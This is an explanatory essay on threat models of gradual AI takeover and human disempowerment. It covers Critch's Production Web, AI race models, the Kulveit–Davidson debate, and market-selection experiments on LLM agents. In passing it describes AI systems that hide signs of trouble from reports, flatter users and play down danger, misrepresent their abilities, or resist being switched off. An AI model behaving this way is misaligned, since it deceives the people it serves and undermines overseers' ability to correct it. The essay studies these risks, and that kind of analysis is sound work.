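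Each quarter multiplies the odds by 1.05, so the number of quarters *t* must satisfy 1.05^*t* = 361. Taking logarithms gives *t* = ln 361 / ln 1.05 = 5.889 / 0.0488, which is about 121 quarters, or thirty years. If the factor is 1.5 instead, *t* = 5.889 / 0.405, or about 14.5, so the delegating companies pass 95 per cent in the fifteenth quarter, less than four years after they started.

Americans would elect a president at least seven times during the slow takeover and perhaps only once during the fast one. After six years at a factor of 1.05, the delegating companies would have only about 15 per cent of the market. The calculation leaves out companies that choose to switch, as most of the pump makers did, so delegation could spread much faster even if its advantage is small.

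A reviewer who has everyone he mentors read Critch's essay objected that nearly all its scenarios assume too much efficiency. He argued that large companies can stay inefficient for a long time and that customers may turn against automated ones. At a factor of 1.05, an inefficient company with a loyal market could last for decades. If enough customers preferred to deal with people, the factor would fall below 1 and the delegating companies would lose ground. Critch and the computer scientist Stuart Russell retold the story in *TASRA* (2023), a classification of large-scale AI risks, with some companies that insist on keeping human workers. Those companies "quickly fall behind" on price, and eventually almost every company has either automated fully or failed. Critch and Russell do not say how large the price difference is, although the outcome in the calculation depends heavily on it.

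### When one company is enough to do the damage

Restraint is harder to maintain when every company has to exercise it. Suppose ten AI laboratories could each take a dangerous shortcut, and harm follows if even one of them does. If each holds back with probability 0.9, independently of the others, the probability that all ten hold back is 0.9^10, or about 0.35. For three equally careful labs, it is 0.9^3, or about 0.73. To match the three, each of the ten would have to hold back with probability of about 0.97.

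Multiplying the probabilities is only correct if the labs decide independently, and coordination is meant to make their decisions depend on one another. Suppose the ten labs agree that each will hold back as long as inspectors confirm that the others are doing so. If the agreement survives nine times out of ten, and all the labs take the shortcut when it collapses, each lab still holds back with probability 0.9, but the probability that all ten do rises from 0.35 to 0.9. Dependence can also make matters worse. Suppose exactly one lab, equally likely to be any of the ten, is always far enough behind to take the shortcut in desperation, while the others hold back. Each lab still holds back with probability 0.9, but the probability that all ten do is zero.

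The 338 participants in *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment* (Fernández Domingos and Han, 2026) did not decide independently either. They raced in pairs, and in each round they chose between safe development, which moved them one step, and unsafe development, which moved them one and a half steps and paid more immediately. Unsafe choices raised a player's own risk of a setback if they won or tied the race, up to a maximum of 10, 60 or 90 per cent depending on the group. The data did not support either of the researchers' predictions, that people would play more safely when the maximum risk was higher and that a player's general attitude to risk would matter.

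The opponent's last move predicted players' choices much better. Players were more likely to choose unsafe development just after their opponent had. Being ahead also tended to make players safer, though the evidence for that was weaker. Fernández Domingos and Han found these patterns only after their main predictions had failed, so another experiment should test them. The players also risked only their own winnings, whereas a lab may endanger everyone. Still, if labs behave this way, one lab's recklessness will spread to others, and its restraint will also spread to some extent.

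### Racing to the Precipice

In *Racing to the Precipice*, Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman (2013) worked out how much safety competing teams would choose, instead of assuming a probability. In their model, *n* teams race to build the first powerful AI. Each team has a capability drawn at random between 0 and a maximum μ, and picks a safety level *s* between 0 (no precautions) and 1 (complete safety). A team's score is its capability minus its safety level, and the highest score wins. The winner's AI works with probability *s* and otherwise causes a disaster. A team values its own success at 1, a disaster at 0 and a rival's success at 1 − *e*, where *e* is the enmity between teams. At *e* = 1, a team considers a rival's success as bad as a disaster. When μ is large, capability affects who wins much more than skipping precautions does.

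The model assumes that teams reach a Nash equilibrium, in which no team can do better by changing only its own choice. In the simplest case, no team knows any team's capability, including its own. If a team cuts its safety level *s* by a tiny amount ε, its chance of winning rises by ε/μ. Winning instead of losing is worth *se* to it, so its expected payoff rises by *se*ε/μ. But it would have won one race in *n* anyway, and the greater risk in those races lowers its expected payoff by ε/*n*. The gain and loss balance when *s* = μ/(*en*), or at complete safety if that number is above 1. More teams or more enmity therefore mean less safety.

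The formulas give the following chances of disaster when enmity is at its maximum (*e* = 1) and μ = 2:

| What each team knows | Two teams | Five teams |
|---|---|---|
| Nobody's capability | 0% | 60% |
| Only its own capability | 33% | 67% |
| Every team's capability | 42% | 67% |

Teams in this example are safest when they know nothing about capabilities. If everyone's capability is public, the leading team always wins, and its safety level is its lead over the second team divided by *e*. A leader that knows a rival is close behind therefore takes few precautions, much as OpenBrain does in *AI 2027* when DeepCent is two months behind. A leader that does not know how close its rivals are has less reason to take risks.

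Adding teams doesn't always increase the danger. When teams know only their own capability, the weak ones take the risks, and with more teams, a weak one is less likely to win. With *e* = 0.5 and μ = 5, the chance of disaster is 3 per cent for two teams and about 1.3 per cent for five. Knowing everyone's capability can be safer than knowing only one's own if enmity is low and cutting corners matters a lot.

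The teams in the model differ only in capability, so replacing one team's leader with another's changes nothing. This is an assumption Armstrong and colleagues made rather than a finding. People's attitudes can still affect the outcome, though. If all five teams became half as hostile, the chance of disaster in the top row of the table would fall from 60 to 20 per cent. Armstrong and colleagues recommend building trust, agreeing on common aims and merging projects.

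A newer model, in Gan's *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI* (2026), deals with speed instead of precautions. A lab that speeds up gets a better chance at a commercial prize but bears only part of the danger it adds. In Gan's main example, three racing labs go from AI that automates machine-learning engineering to AI that surpasses human scientists in every field in 18 months, with a 75 per cent chance of catastrophe. A common rule on how much computing power they put into research would stretch this to 69 months and cut the chance to about 4 per cent. If just one lab slows to that pace, its rivals slow only partly, and the benefit is much smaller. The 18 months and 75 per cent come from a scenario by the AI Futures Project, and Gan chose the strength of the competition so that the labs would race at that speed. The results therefore illustrate how much a common rule could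 achieve if labs race that hard, but are not evidence that they do.

Gan also finds that if every lab published its findings immediately, all of them would slow to the coordinated pace, because none could get ahead. Real publication falls well short of this, since it comes late and labs keep some of their work secret. *Racing to the Precipice* reached a different result about information because its labs share their progress rather than their findings, and learning that a rival is close gives a lab a reason to hurry.

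### Would a company run by aligned AI abandon its owners?

Christiano raised the main objection to the Production Web in the discussion under Critch's essay. He thought the great mystery of the story was why the shareholders end up with nothing. If every company's AI were aligned with its shareholders, each company would still automate, join the web and produce as efficiently as any other, but it would spend the proceeds on what its shareholders want, including their own survival. If food or oxygen ran short, its AI would work as hard to secure them as it had to build factories. Christiano also asked why an aligned chief executive would not tell the board where things were heading.

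Critch replied that alignment comes in degrees. At first the automated chief executive meets regularly with the board, which corrects its course. The board then realises that these meetings make the company slower than its rivals, and tells the AI to act without consulting it. The AI may warn that its decisions will fit the board's wishes less well, but the board goes ahead. Every board would like the others to stop doing this, but they fail to reach an agreement. Critch blamed the outcome mainly on that failure, and wanted more researchers to work on cooperation between companies and countries.

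Christiano was not persuaded, because he considered an AI that keeps its owners happy from day to day while drifting away from what they want a textbook case of misalignment. His own *Another (outer) alignment failure story*, which he posted after reading Critch's, describes a similar economy of automated factories that nobody understands. People keep repairing their systems, with some success, but the systems learn to keep any sign of trouble out of the reports. Nobody can stop alone without becoming militarily irrelevant, and experts looking back can't find a sudden event that they could have avoided. This ending is as hard to blame on one decision as Critch's, but Christiano attributes it to what the AI systems are trying to do.

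They also disagreed about how quickly organisations that keep human values would lose ground. Critch feared that organisations interested only in growth would outcompete those that also care about people. Christiano thought this would happen very slowly. He estimated that someone who saves 95 per cent of their income in a world where the average is 99 per cent would lose about half their share of the world's wealth by the time the economy had grown ten-thousandfold. If wealth grows in proportion to saving, the loss is closer to a third, which strengthens his case. This is the same market-share calculation as before, with a factor very close to 1. Critch answered that the advantage could be larger early on, because people who want influence would copy or invest in the ruthless organisations, helping them spread.

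Christiano seems to be right about the shareholders. Competition can explain why a board stops checking its AI, but not why the unchecked AI drifts towards something that kills the board. That drift requires at least a small fault in the AI. How far competition is responsible then depends on how much work checking takes, as another commenter suggested. If a few people could correct the AI in a couple of days, a board that skips the work is mainly giving in to competitive pressure. If correcting it would take a large part of the human effort that went into training the system, the main problem is alignment. Critch agreed with a reader that fixing either the coordination failure or the alignment failure would make the story implausible.

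### What stays the same in every version

Critch's three slow versions vary who automates and in what order, but in all of them automation wins and governments fall behind. He writes that it doesn't matter how or when banks and governments lose track of the companies, "only that they fall behind eventually". Critch therefore assumes the ending, just as *AI 2027* assumes the 6–4 vote in both of its endings. The versions show that the same pressure could lead to the same outcome by several routes, so protecting one profession or reforming one industry might achieve little. They can't show that the pressure would defeat every choice, because Critch wrote them so that no powerful choice succeeds.

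The most obvious candidate is an agreement between the largest governments. Version 1c comes closest to testing this, but its countries compete for the web's companies and never try to act together. One commenter pointed out that the United States, its main allies and China produce about two-fifths of the world's output, by the commenter's figures, and have regulated companies for much weaker reasons than preventing human extinction. Aligned AI advisers would presumably warn these governments, which are few enough to bargain. Even without bargaining, two governments that each hold back with probability 0.9 would both do so with probability 0.81. Critch was less hopeful, and saw at least a 10 per cent chance that two or more cultures would race each other into extinction this century by gradually giving up control over their technology.

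The 2023 retelling makes the role of collective choice clearer. Critch and Russell list four steps: AI spreads while it is useful, competition moves control from people to AI, people fail to agree on when to slow down, and the finished web has no economic reason to protect people. The third step is a failure to decide, and an agreement at that point would change the outcome. The story also ends before extinction is certain. People still have to decide when and how to stop the web by force, and the best result is a shutdown followed by decades of hardship and possibly famine. Critch and Russell cite US food and drug regulation as a precedent for acting earlier, because it protects people from harms too gradual for any one consumer to notice, such as those caused by traces of lead.

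By 2024, Critch had come to give individual attitudes a larger role in the process. He estimated about a 50 per cent chance that humanity would gradually cede the Earth to AI and die out. He expected 1 to 10 per cent of people to accept this willingly and gain power by helping it happen. He had also co-founded a healthcare company, partly to strengthen an industry that serves people rather than machines.

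## Gradual disempowerment, and whether a few dozen leaders could stop it

Critch's Production Web is mainly about companies. In *Gradual Disempowerment*, Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues (2025) apply similar reasoning to governments and culture. They argue that people could permanently lose the ability to command resources or influence events, even if AI improves step by step and no AI plots against anyone. The six researchers released the paper in January and published a shorter version as a position paper at the International Conference on Machine Learning in July.

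### Why institutions have served people

Economies, states and cultures serve people fairly well at present, partly because people steer them deliberately by voting, striking or boycotting companies. Kulveit and colleagues think it matters more that these systems cannot work without people. About 60 per cent of American GDP goes to labour and about 70 per cent is consumer spending, so businesses mostly sell to people who earn their money by working. Governments need taxpayers, officials and soldiers, and soldiers can refuse to fire on a crowd. Even harmful ideologies have needed living followers, and a community that ruined itself for an idea tended to lose out to its neighbours, which limited the damage.

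AI that does the work better and more cheaply would remove this dependence. Kulveit and colleagues compare the result to *rentier states*, whose governments live on oil revenue or similar income instead of taxing their citizens. These governments need less from the population and can buy the loyalty of elites and the army. The effect isn't automatic, since Norway was a democracy before it found oil and still is one. But David Duvenaud, a computer scientist at the University of Toronto and one of the paper's authors, told 80,000 Hours that "life can only get so bad when you're needed," and he thinks being useful has protected people more than good intentions have.

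The paper describes two degrees of disempowerment. In *relative disempowerment*, people may grow richer while their share of influence shrinks. In *absolute disempowerment*, they struggle to meet basic needs even as the economy booms, for instance because AI-run businesses can outbid them for land and energy.

### One chain through three systems

Kulveit and colleagues list the links between the economy, the state and culture separately, but an invented example can connect them. Suppose the pump makers have already automated their purchasing, and AI becomes good enough to do nearly all their other work. The directors of one company can refuse to dismiss their staff, but rivals that automate will then undersell them, and they may lose the company. Refusing also becomes harder over time, because young people who expect no jobs in engineering stop training for it.

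As wages shrink, the government collects less tax from workers and more from companies that own AI. Those companies use their profits to lobby against limits on automation, much as the tobacco industry spent decades influencing laws and public attitudes. Ministers can still refuse them and require human approval for important decisions, or tax AI revenue and subsidise human jobs. This would sacrifice some economic growth, and the more a rule costs companies, the harder they will try to get round it. If other countries don't follow, the strongest economies may be in countries where people have the least influence.

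The government then uses some of its new revenue to pay unemployed citizens an income. This helps them, but they now depend on a state that no longer depends on their work or taxes. Voters can demand that people be put back in charge, but Duvenaud expects politicians to promise this and fail to deliver, because slowing automation would put their country at a disadvantage. Strikes achieve nothing when nobody has a job. Protest is still possible, but a government with automated surveillance and police can break it up early, without relying on officers who might refuse an order. Duvenaud also thinks a government that tolerates protest would face constant campaigns for larger payments, because unemployed citizens would have the time to run them.

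Meanwhile, the companies can afford to buy media outlets, and they sell AI tutors, therapists and friends. People get used to relying on AI, and objecting to it starts to seem old-fashioned. Anyone can refuse to use it, but refusing will isolate them if news, entertainment and much of their friends' conversation pass through AI.

The change in attitudes then affects the pump makers. Public disapproval can hurt an industry by making it hard to recruit talented people, but this doesn't affect an industry that no longer recruits people. Customers who like dealing with AI also won't pay extra for pumps made by a company that employs humans. A director who still wants to keep human staff now gets less help from customers, voters and ministers than at the start.

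Someone could refuse at every point in this chain, but each refusal is harder if the earlier ones have failed. Kulveit and colleagues predict that "those who resist these pressures will eventually be displaced by those who do not". But the same links can also work in people's favour. A law that protects jobs also protects tax revenue from wages, and with it the government's reason to listen to workers. Since the three systems serve people fairly well today, they might help keep one another that way. In a later discussion, one co-author conceded that the feedback could run in either direction, but thought it could easily go wrong.

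### Why would the people at the top allow it?

Tom Davidson, who has also studied how a small group could use AI to stage a coup, doubts that the chain would reach the people in charge. In *Thoughts on Gradual Disempowerment* (2025), he accepts that people will stop earning wages, but argues that they will still receive profits because they own the companies and machines, and that AI can invest the money for them. If AI systems somehow earned their own income, governments could tax more than half of it and hand it out. People with money would also still decide which culture sells. People harmed by AI content would visibly do badly, and others would copy those who were doing well.

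Davidson's main objection is that leaders would have little reason to go on competing until they lost power themselves. A few states, chiefly the United States and China, and a few companies lead in AI, and he thinks that dozens of people control them. If researchers solve alignment, these people will have truthful, superintelligent assistants that can warn them they are heading for disaster.

Davidson thinks the leaders could coordinate fairly easily because governments can regulate companies, only a few parties have to agree, and AI can help them negotiate. They will also deal with one another repeatedly, so each side can punish a broken promise by breaking its own. As a last resort, leaders could stay in a bunker during a ferocious competition and afterwards control whatever their AI delegates had won.

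He also sees less urgency than with other AI risks. A coup or an AI takeover may be over before anyone can respond, but people would have years to study a gradual loss of influence, with AI to help them. He also doesn't think that handing decisions to AI is necessarily bad. If an AI has better judgement and better motives than the people it replaces, refusing to let it decide could be a grave mistake. *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (2026), an analysis of possible routes to catastrophe, defines disempowerment as permanent only if people lose both their influence and every realistic means of getting it back. This definition supports him, because under it people who delegate a great deal but can still change the AI's objectives have not been permanently disempowered.

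### Most people or everyone

Davidson finds the argument much more convincing as an account of how *most* people could lose power. Once citizens' work has no economic value, a state has less reason to look after them. Owners, executives and officials could then end up with nearly all the power by letting markets take their course, without anyone setting out to seize control. He thinks the paper makes a real contribution by describing this route to extreme inequality.

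Decision moments could still occur if a few dozen people kept power, but not if everyone had lost it. The difference might matter little to an ordinary citizen.

Davidson guesses that everyone losing power despite solved alignment is about ten times less likely than extreme concentration of power or a catastrophe caused by misalignment. This estimate is relative, so someone who put the chance of those disasters at 30 per cent would put the chance of this one at 3 per cent. Duvenaud told Rob Wiblin that he sees a 70 to 80 per cent chance that almost everything he values will have been destroyed by 2100, but his figure includes sudden catastrophes. The future he considers most likely is some gradual disempowerment followed by a failure of alignment or a much faster takeover. Davidson would count many of those futures as misalignment or concentrated power, so the two men disagree less than it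 seems from their estimates.

### Twenty companies and several blocs

Davidson then tried to make the strongest case against his own view. He imagined about twenty companies building the most advanced AI, with separate efforts in the United States, China, Europe and the Middle East, and hundreds of other firms adapting it for customers. The AI systems are misaligned but don't seek power, and anyone who deploys them gains a large competitive advantage.

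People like to think well of what they do, so their beliefs shift to justify it. They decide that an AI may reasonably spend some resources on its own aims, even worthless ones such as making paperclips. Some adopt *successionism*, the view that AI should take over from humanity, and others stop caring about anything more than twenty years ahead. Customers prefer AI that flatters them and plays down the danger, so developers gradually stop offering AI that is honest about it. People who see what is happening disapprove of AI companies and start fewer of them, so their share of the world's wealth shrinks. In the end, anyone who wants to compete has to use AI that gives them a tiny benefit and diverts more than 99 per cent of the value to its own aims.

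This version has hundreds of leaders, including officials, company owners and senior staff. They expect to survive, so they have little selfish reason to stop. Some refuse to deal with rivals whose past conduct they cannot forgive, even when a deal would benefit both sides. They also cannot verify one another's AI. One country's AI would have to inspect the training data and code of another's to be sure the other AI will keep a promise, but the second country won't admit an inspector that might pass its secrets to a competitor.

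Davidson found this story coherent and more convincing than he had expected, but still unlikely. He thought power would be more concentrated than in the story, which would make an agreement easier. Radical cultural change also often happens because an older generation dies, which he did not expect here. One of the paper's authors replied that old people usually lose influence well before they die, once they stop working and lose touch, and that AI could put almost everyone in that position.

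Davidson also considered how the story would go if the alignment problem were solved. Companies that could make AI truthful would have to sell flattering AI instead, and end up deceiving even their own staff. He doubted that this could go far, because AI has to be truthful wherever someone can check its answers, and that honesty might well carry over to other subjects. Employees would also have strong reasons to want truthful AI for themselves.

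### Are the leaders in charge?

Kulveit rejected the idea that dozens of people control the leading states and companies. He wrote that the person nominally in charge is often more like a servant of the institution. He expects a government's AI to be loyal to the government as an institution, so that officials end up approving whatever it proposes. He argued that an AI loyal to the president personally would mean the United States had become a dictatorship, which both the state and its citizens would resist. Davidson asked why the officials wouldn't see their loss of power coming and change the AI's goals, and why an AI loyal to the state wouldn't pursue the state's formal aims, such as protecting its people.

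Kulveit's view implies that the heads of these institutions would fail the replacement test, since a different president would approve the same proposals. That is plausible for everyday government, where few leaders can overrule their officials on everything. It is less plausible once leaders learn that they are about to lose power, because they have much less reason to defer to their officials.

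Kulveit gave His Majesty's Revenue and Customs, the British tax authority, as an example of power that survives only in name. Medieval kings had a large say in the customs their officers collected and could spend the money, but today's king has almost no such power. A reader objected that kings did not lose their power quietly. Charles I fought Parliament and was executed, James II lost his throne, and later British kings gave way peacefully partly because they knew what happened to those who resisted. On this reading, the history of the monarchy looks more like an AI takeover by force, after which other countries surrender. The same reader granted that the best writers were mostly commoners and that they persuaded some kings and aristocrats to give up power willingly, which does resemble the cultural route in the paper.

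Duvenaud prefers the example of the English aristocracy before the Industrial Revolution. The aristocrats owned the land, had political connections and could see industry growing, but they mostly missed out on the new wealth. This suggests that ownership and good information may not be enough to protect an elite. But the industrialists who overtook the aristocrats were also people, so the example shows one human elite replacing another. Duvenaud acknowledges that he has no "slam-dunk story" for why people would fail to keep even a small share of the machines' output.

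Another author thought that well-informed leaders might give up power deliberately. A leader could accept a deal that offers a hundred years of wealth and power, after which the leader's AI takes over and does as it pleases. Each such deal puts pressure on other leaders, because even those who care about the distant future need power now to have any influence later. Leaders who want to cooperate instead must agree on how to divide the gains, and no division is obviously correct. Davidson objected that this story still involves misalignment, since a leader with aligned AI could hand over to a successor that shares the leader's values. The author replied that aligning AI may make it perform much worse. Competition could then stop people from using aligned AI even if they knew how to build it.

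### Whether good advice would be enough

Davidson's objection depends heavily on truthful advisers, and Duvenaud agrees that they are the best reason for hope. He doubts they would be enough, because people can all see a disaster coming and still fail to prevent it, as when each side's efforts to protect itself before a world war make war more likely. He also expects governments to keep the most loyal AI for themselves and leave citizens with "hobbled civilian versions" that won't help them organise against the state. Such restrictions would shift power from ordinary people to Davidson's few dozen leaders.

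Relying on an adviser also changes the person being advised. *Individual Disempowerment through an Advice Channel* (2026) presents a formal model of an AI that can only talk. The AI gains control as its user stops second-guessing it, at a rate that depends on what it tells the user. A developer who checks before release that no single answer can do much harm would therefore miss the danger, which builds up over many answers.

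*The Chancellor Trap* (2026) compares officials who approve AI recommendations to the emperor in Ming China, who marked in red ink the documents that others had drafted. An official who wrongly overrides an AI takes the full blame, while one who follows a bad recommendation can point to the system's reputation, so signing is usually safer for the official. This habit might do little harm if the AI is aligned and truthful, and the AI could even warn against it. It is more dangerous if the AI is reliable on checkable questions but subtly wrong on others, because people would stop checking after seeing its good record.

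### How strong is the pressure?

Formal work on disempowerment has so far focused more on measuring it than on explaining what drives it. *A Formal Model of How Artificial Intelligence Erodes Human Agency* (Moon and Boudreaux, 2026) uses social choice theory, the mathematics of group decisions. A *decisive coalition* is a group that can settle a choice if its members agree, and it is minimal if it needs every one of them. Moon and Boudreaux propose tracking how decisive coalitions are distributed, how small the minimal ones are and who belongs to them.

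In a committee of five people that votes by majority, any three members can settle a question, so there are ten minimal coalitions. If the committee gives two AI systems a vote each, a majority becomes four out of seven. There are then 35 minimal coalitions, only five of which consist entirely of people. The people still outnumber the AI systems, but they now need four of their five votes to decide anything on their own, instead of three. People can also lose power if fewer of them have a vote, or if AI chooses which options reach them.

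Moon and Boudreaux's model ends with a single minimal coalition that decides everything. The coalition could consist of a few powerful people or entirely of AI, so it covers both outcomes that Davidson distinguishes. Telling which has happened requires knowing who the members are.

Such measurements could show how far control has shifted, but not whether leaders could stop the shift. That depends on how strong competition is compared with the leaders' interest in stopping it, which is the main point in dispute. Davidson complained that the paper was too abstract to judge this. He wanted concrete examples of harmful things that people would have strong incentives to do, such as ceasing to grow food. Duvenaud said it was "not at all clear" whether competition or better coordination would win in the long run.

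In a simple repeated game, whether leaders do better by holding back depends on how much they value future gains and how long a breach stays hidden. Suppose two blocs agree to hold back, and each gains 3 a year while both do. A bloc that secretly breaks the agreement gains 5 a year until the other notices, after which both race permanently and gain 1 a year. Let δ be the value a leader puts on a gain next year relative to the same gain this year, and let *k* be the number of years a breach stays hidden. With later years discounted by δ, the average yearly gain from breaking the agreement is 5(1 − δ^*k*) + δ^*k*, or 5 − 4δ^*k*. Holding back yields 3, so it is better when δ^*k* is above 0.5.

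If breaches are detected within a year, any leader with a δ above 0.5 keeps the agreement. If detection takes four years, δ has to be above 0.84. A leader with a δ of 0.8 would keep the agreement if breaches stayed hidden for three years but break it if they stayed hidden for four. Davidson's optimism is justified if leaders are patient and AI makes cheating easy to detect. Both conditions are less likely to hold in his counter-story, because people stop caring about the future and countries can't inspect one another's AI.

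The threat of punishment also has to be credible. If the bloc that breaks away gains a lead its rival can never close, that bloc keeps gaining 5 a year, and holding back isn't worthwhile however patient its leaders are. RAND has published a framework for judging when economic feedback turns a temporary technological lead into a lasting constraint on a rival. Leaders who mistake a temporary lead for a permanent one may race without needing to.

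Governments probably do have a real choice, because so few actors are involved. Competition seldom destroys a large state quickly, so the pressure on its leaders comes mostly from what they expect rivals to do, and inspections can ease that pressure. The directors of a pump company have less freedom, because they can lose their customers within a few years.

It is less certain that leaders would use this choice to protect the distant future. In the game, a leader with a δ of 0.95 is patient enough to keep the agreement even if breaches stay hidden for thirteen years. But the same leader gives everything after the first hundred years only 0.95^100, or about 0.6 per cent, of the total weight. Such a leader would have good reason to stop a race that threatened disaster within a decade, but could still accept the deal in which the AI takes over after a century.

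## Selection among AI agents in a simulated market

Kulveit and Davidson based their arguments about the strength of competition mostly on history and imagined futures. In October 2026, researchers studied the effects of competition on real AI agents, in a market small enough that they could read every agent's instructions. Their experiment bears on an argument by Dan Hendrycks of the Center for AI Safety. In *Natural Selection Favors AIs over Humans* (2023), he predicted that rivalry between companies and between armies would spread AI agents that deceive people and gain power, even if nobody wanted such agents.

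The prediction rests on two premises, that natural selection may become a dominant force in AI development and that it tends to produce selfish behaviour. By *selfish*, Hendrycks means behaviour that helps an AI spread at others' expense, whether or not the AI intends it. If one company tells its agents never to break the law and a rival tells its agents not to get caught, the rival's agents have the same options plus some profitable illegal ones, so they will usually earn more and other companies will copy them. Likewise, an AI that is hard to switch off will tend to outlast one that is easy to switch off. A careful developer can't prevent this alone, because less careful developers will build agents that outcompete its own. Hendrycks allows that unprecedented global coordination could stop the competition and therefore the selection.

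Hendrycks uses the biologist Richard Lewontin's three conditions to show that selection applies to AI: variation, inheritance and unequal spread. AI meets all three easily. Companies adapt agents to different jobs, developers reuse data and designs even when they train a model from scratch, and customers abandon some products for others. But the conditions guarantee only that some traits will spread. Which traits spread depends on what the environment rewards, and in Hendrycks's examples it rewards rule-breaking.

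### Twenty agents doing sums

Pilgrim, Krupenye and colleagues (2026) deliberately set up the three conditions in *LLM Evolution in a Simple Simulated Market*. Each market had 20 agents, which all ran on Anthropic's language model Claude Sonnet 4.6 and differed only in their *system prompt*, the standing instructions a model reads before each task. The first 20 prompts were variations on a two-sentence original that described an assistant for an arithmetic service and told it to submit a number. In each of 25 rounds, every agent had to solve the same problem, such as 60494 × 65125 − 15306 × 43936.

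Each agent started with 1,000 units of currency and earned 100 for every answer, right or wrong. In one market, agents lost 500 units for each wrong answer. In the other, they instead paid 1 unit for every *token* (a word or part of a word) they wrote. Agents whose balance fell below zero went bankrupt and left the market. To replace each one, the researchers randomly picked one of the five survivors with the highest profit per round and had Claude rewrite its prompt "with variation". The new agent inherited only this rewritten prompt.

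The researchers never told the agents how the market paid or that they could go bankrupt. The agents got no feedback and had no memory of earlier rounds, and the model that rewrote the prompts knew nothing about the market either. None of them could have planned a response. Pilgrim and colleagues ran each market ten times, along with a neutral version that had no payments:

| Condition | Accuracy, first to last round | Tokens per answer, first to last round |
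|---|---|---|
| Errors fined | 37% to 94% | 312 to 443 |
| Tokens charged | 37% to 10% | 309 to 160 |
| Neutral | 38% to 67% | 310 to 383 |

The prompts that survived when errors cost money included "You are a rigorous mathematics assistant" and "Double-check your calculations", while those that survived when tokens cost money included "You are a silent calculator" and "Do not write a single word".

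The two markets put about the same initial pressure on the agents. The average agent in the first market was 37 per cent accurate and paid 315 units a round in fines, while the average agent in the second wrote 309 tokens a round and paid 309 units for them. Each agent earned 100 units a round for answering, so the average losses were 215 and 209 units. To break even, an agent had to get four in five answers right in the first market, or write no more than 100 tokens in the second. By the end, the average agent in the first market was comfortably profitable, but the average agent in the second was still losing 60 units a round, so bankruptcies were almost three times as frequent in the second market over the whole run.

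### What rewriting does on its own

The neutral version controlled for any habits Claude might have when rewriting prompts. If Claude tended to add advice about working carefully, accuracy could rise without any selection. In this version, the researchers removed two agents at random each round and replaced them with rewritten copies of randomly chosen agents. Prompts still varied and passed to new agents, but an agent's success no longer affected whether its prompt spread.

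Accuracy in the neutral version rose from 38 to 67 per cent. Neither this rise nor the rise in tokens was statistically significant after correcting for twelve tests. But because there were only ten runs, and answers became both longer and more accurate, Pilgrim and colleagues could not rule out a bias in the rewriting.

That changes how much of each result selection can explain. Rewriting alone may account for about half of the 57-point rise from 37 to 94 per cent, so the fairer comparison is between 94 and 67 per cent, a difference that was still significant. The fall to 10 per cent is the stronger result, because any bias in the rewriting was pushing accuracy up. The researchers could not attribute the longer answers in the first market to selection, since agents in the neutral version ended up writing almost as much.

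### Why accuracy fell when nothing rewarded mistakes

When tokens cost money, agents earned the same for wrong answers as for right ones. But language models do hard sums much better when they write out the steps. The researchers had switched off the model's separate thinking mode, so any working had to appear in the answer, where the market charged for it. Agents that skipped the working saved money and got the sums wrong.

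Biologists call such characteristics *correlated traits*, because selection on one also changes the other. Across all 1,751 agents, the correlation between tokens written and accuracy was 0.82. It was nearly as high in the neutral version, at 0.78, so it came from the model rather than the market.

The Price equation, which Hendrycks cites as the general mathematics of selection, shows how this works. Let *z* be a trait such as accuracy and *w* the number of copies an agent leaves in the next round, including itself if it survives. The change in the average trait is

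Δz̄ = Cov(*w*, *z*)/w̄ + E(*w*Δ*z*)/w̄,

where a bar means an average and E an expected value. The first term is negative if accurate agents leave fewer copies, whatever the reason. The second measures how copies differ from their parents, which is the effect the neutral version was meant to reveal.

Suppose half the agents write out their working and get 80 per cent of answers right, while the other half answer silently and get 10 per cent right. Average accuracy is 45 per cent. If tokens are expensive, agents that write out their working might leave 0.5 copies each and silent agents 1.5. Silent agents then make up three-quarters of the next round, and average accuracy falls to 27.5 per cent, even though the payment rule does not include accuracy. The covariance between accuracy and number of copies is −0.175, which equals the fall of 17.5 percentage points.

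Pilgrim and colleagues note that an agent that costs little and gives useless answers resembles the selfish behaviour Hendrycks described, though only to a degree, since getting sums wrong is neither deception nor a bid for power. They also describe an experiment closer to Hendrycks's fears, by Ying and colleagues, in which agents bidding for contracts learned to misrepresent their abilities. But those agents rewrote their own instructions after reflecting on their performance, so they changed through individual learning rather than blind selection.

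### Who chose the outcome

No agent in the simulated market decided to become inaccurate, and persuading one to work more carefully would have bankrupted it sooner. The experiment therefore supports the central claim of a selection account, that competition can change how a population behaves without anyone in it choosing the change. It also clearly passes the companion to the replacement test. Both markets used the same model, original prompt and arithmetic questions, and changing the payment rule lowered final accuracy from 94 to 10 per cent.

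But people wrote the payment rule. Their choice of what to charge for came close to being a decision moment in this small simulation, because a different choice would have reversed the result. The market also had no customers who could refuse to pay for wrong answers. Suppose a buyer charged agents for tokens and also fined them for errors, and had to choose between agents like those in the two final populations. The accurate agents make errors 6 per cent of the time and write 443 tokens, while the silent ones make errors 90 per cent of the time and write 160. The accurate agents lose less money if the fine *F* satisfies 0.06*F* + 443 < 0.90*F* + 160, or is above about 337 units. The researchers' other market charged 500 for each error. They did not test a market with both charges, but suggest it as a follow-up.

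Buyers who can check answers would probably notice a silent calculator that is wrong nine times out of ten. Pilgrim and colleagues expect more trouble with work that buyers can't or don't bother to check. Nearly all real AI systems limit or charge for tokens, so the pressure towards short answers also exists outside the simulation.

The experiment used a single model, so it can't show whether other models would respond to the same pressure in the same way. An earlier study suggests that the model matters. As Pilgrim and colleagues report, Vallinder and Hughes had agents play a game in which they could donate to one another over ten generations, with the more successful half surviving each time. Cooperation increased among agents built on Claude 3.5 Sonnet, decreased among those built on GPT-4o and did not reliably increase among those built on Gemini 1.5. These results count against a general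 rule that competition favours selfish AI, although the design could not separate the effects of selection from those of bias in how agents passed on their strategies.

### When users copy whoever is doing well

People often switch to a different AI because a friend's works better, so bankruptcy is a crude form of competition. In *Evaluating Collective Behaviour of Hundreds of LLM Agents*, Willis, Zhao and colleagues (2026) simulated 512 users who switch in this way. Each user had an AI assistant from one of three companies and told it to be either selfish or public-spirited. The assistants wrote strategies for three games in which individual and common interests conflict, and the simulation played the strategies against one another. Users then compared their earnings with those of a random peer and sometimes copied that peer's model and instruction.

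In one of the games, each player either keeps 1 unit or puts it into a common pot, which doubles and is divided equally. If everyone contributes, everyone gets 2, and if nobody does, everyone gets 1. In a group of four, a contributor gets back 0.5 of their own unit and loses the other 0.5. In a group of 64, they get back only about 0.03 and lose the rest.

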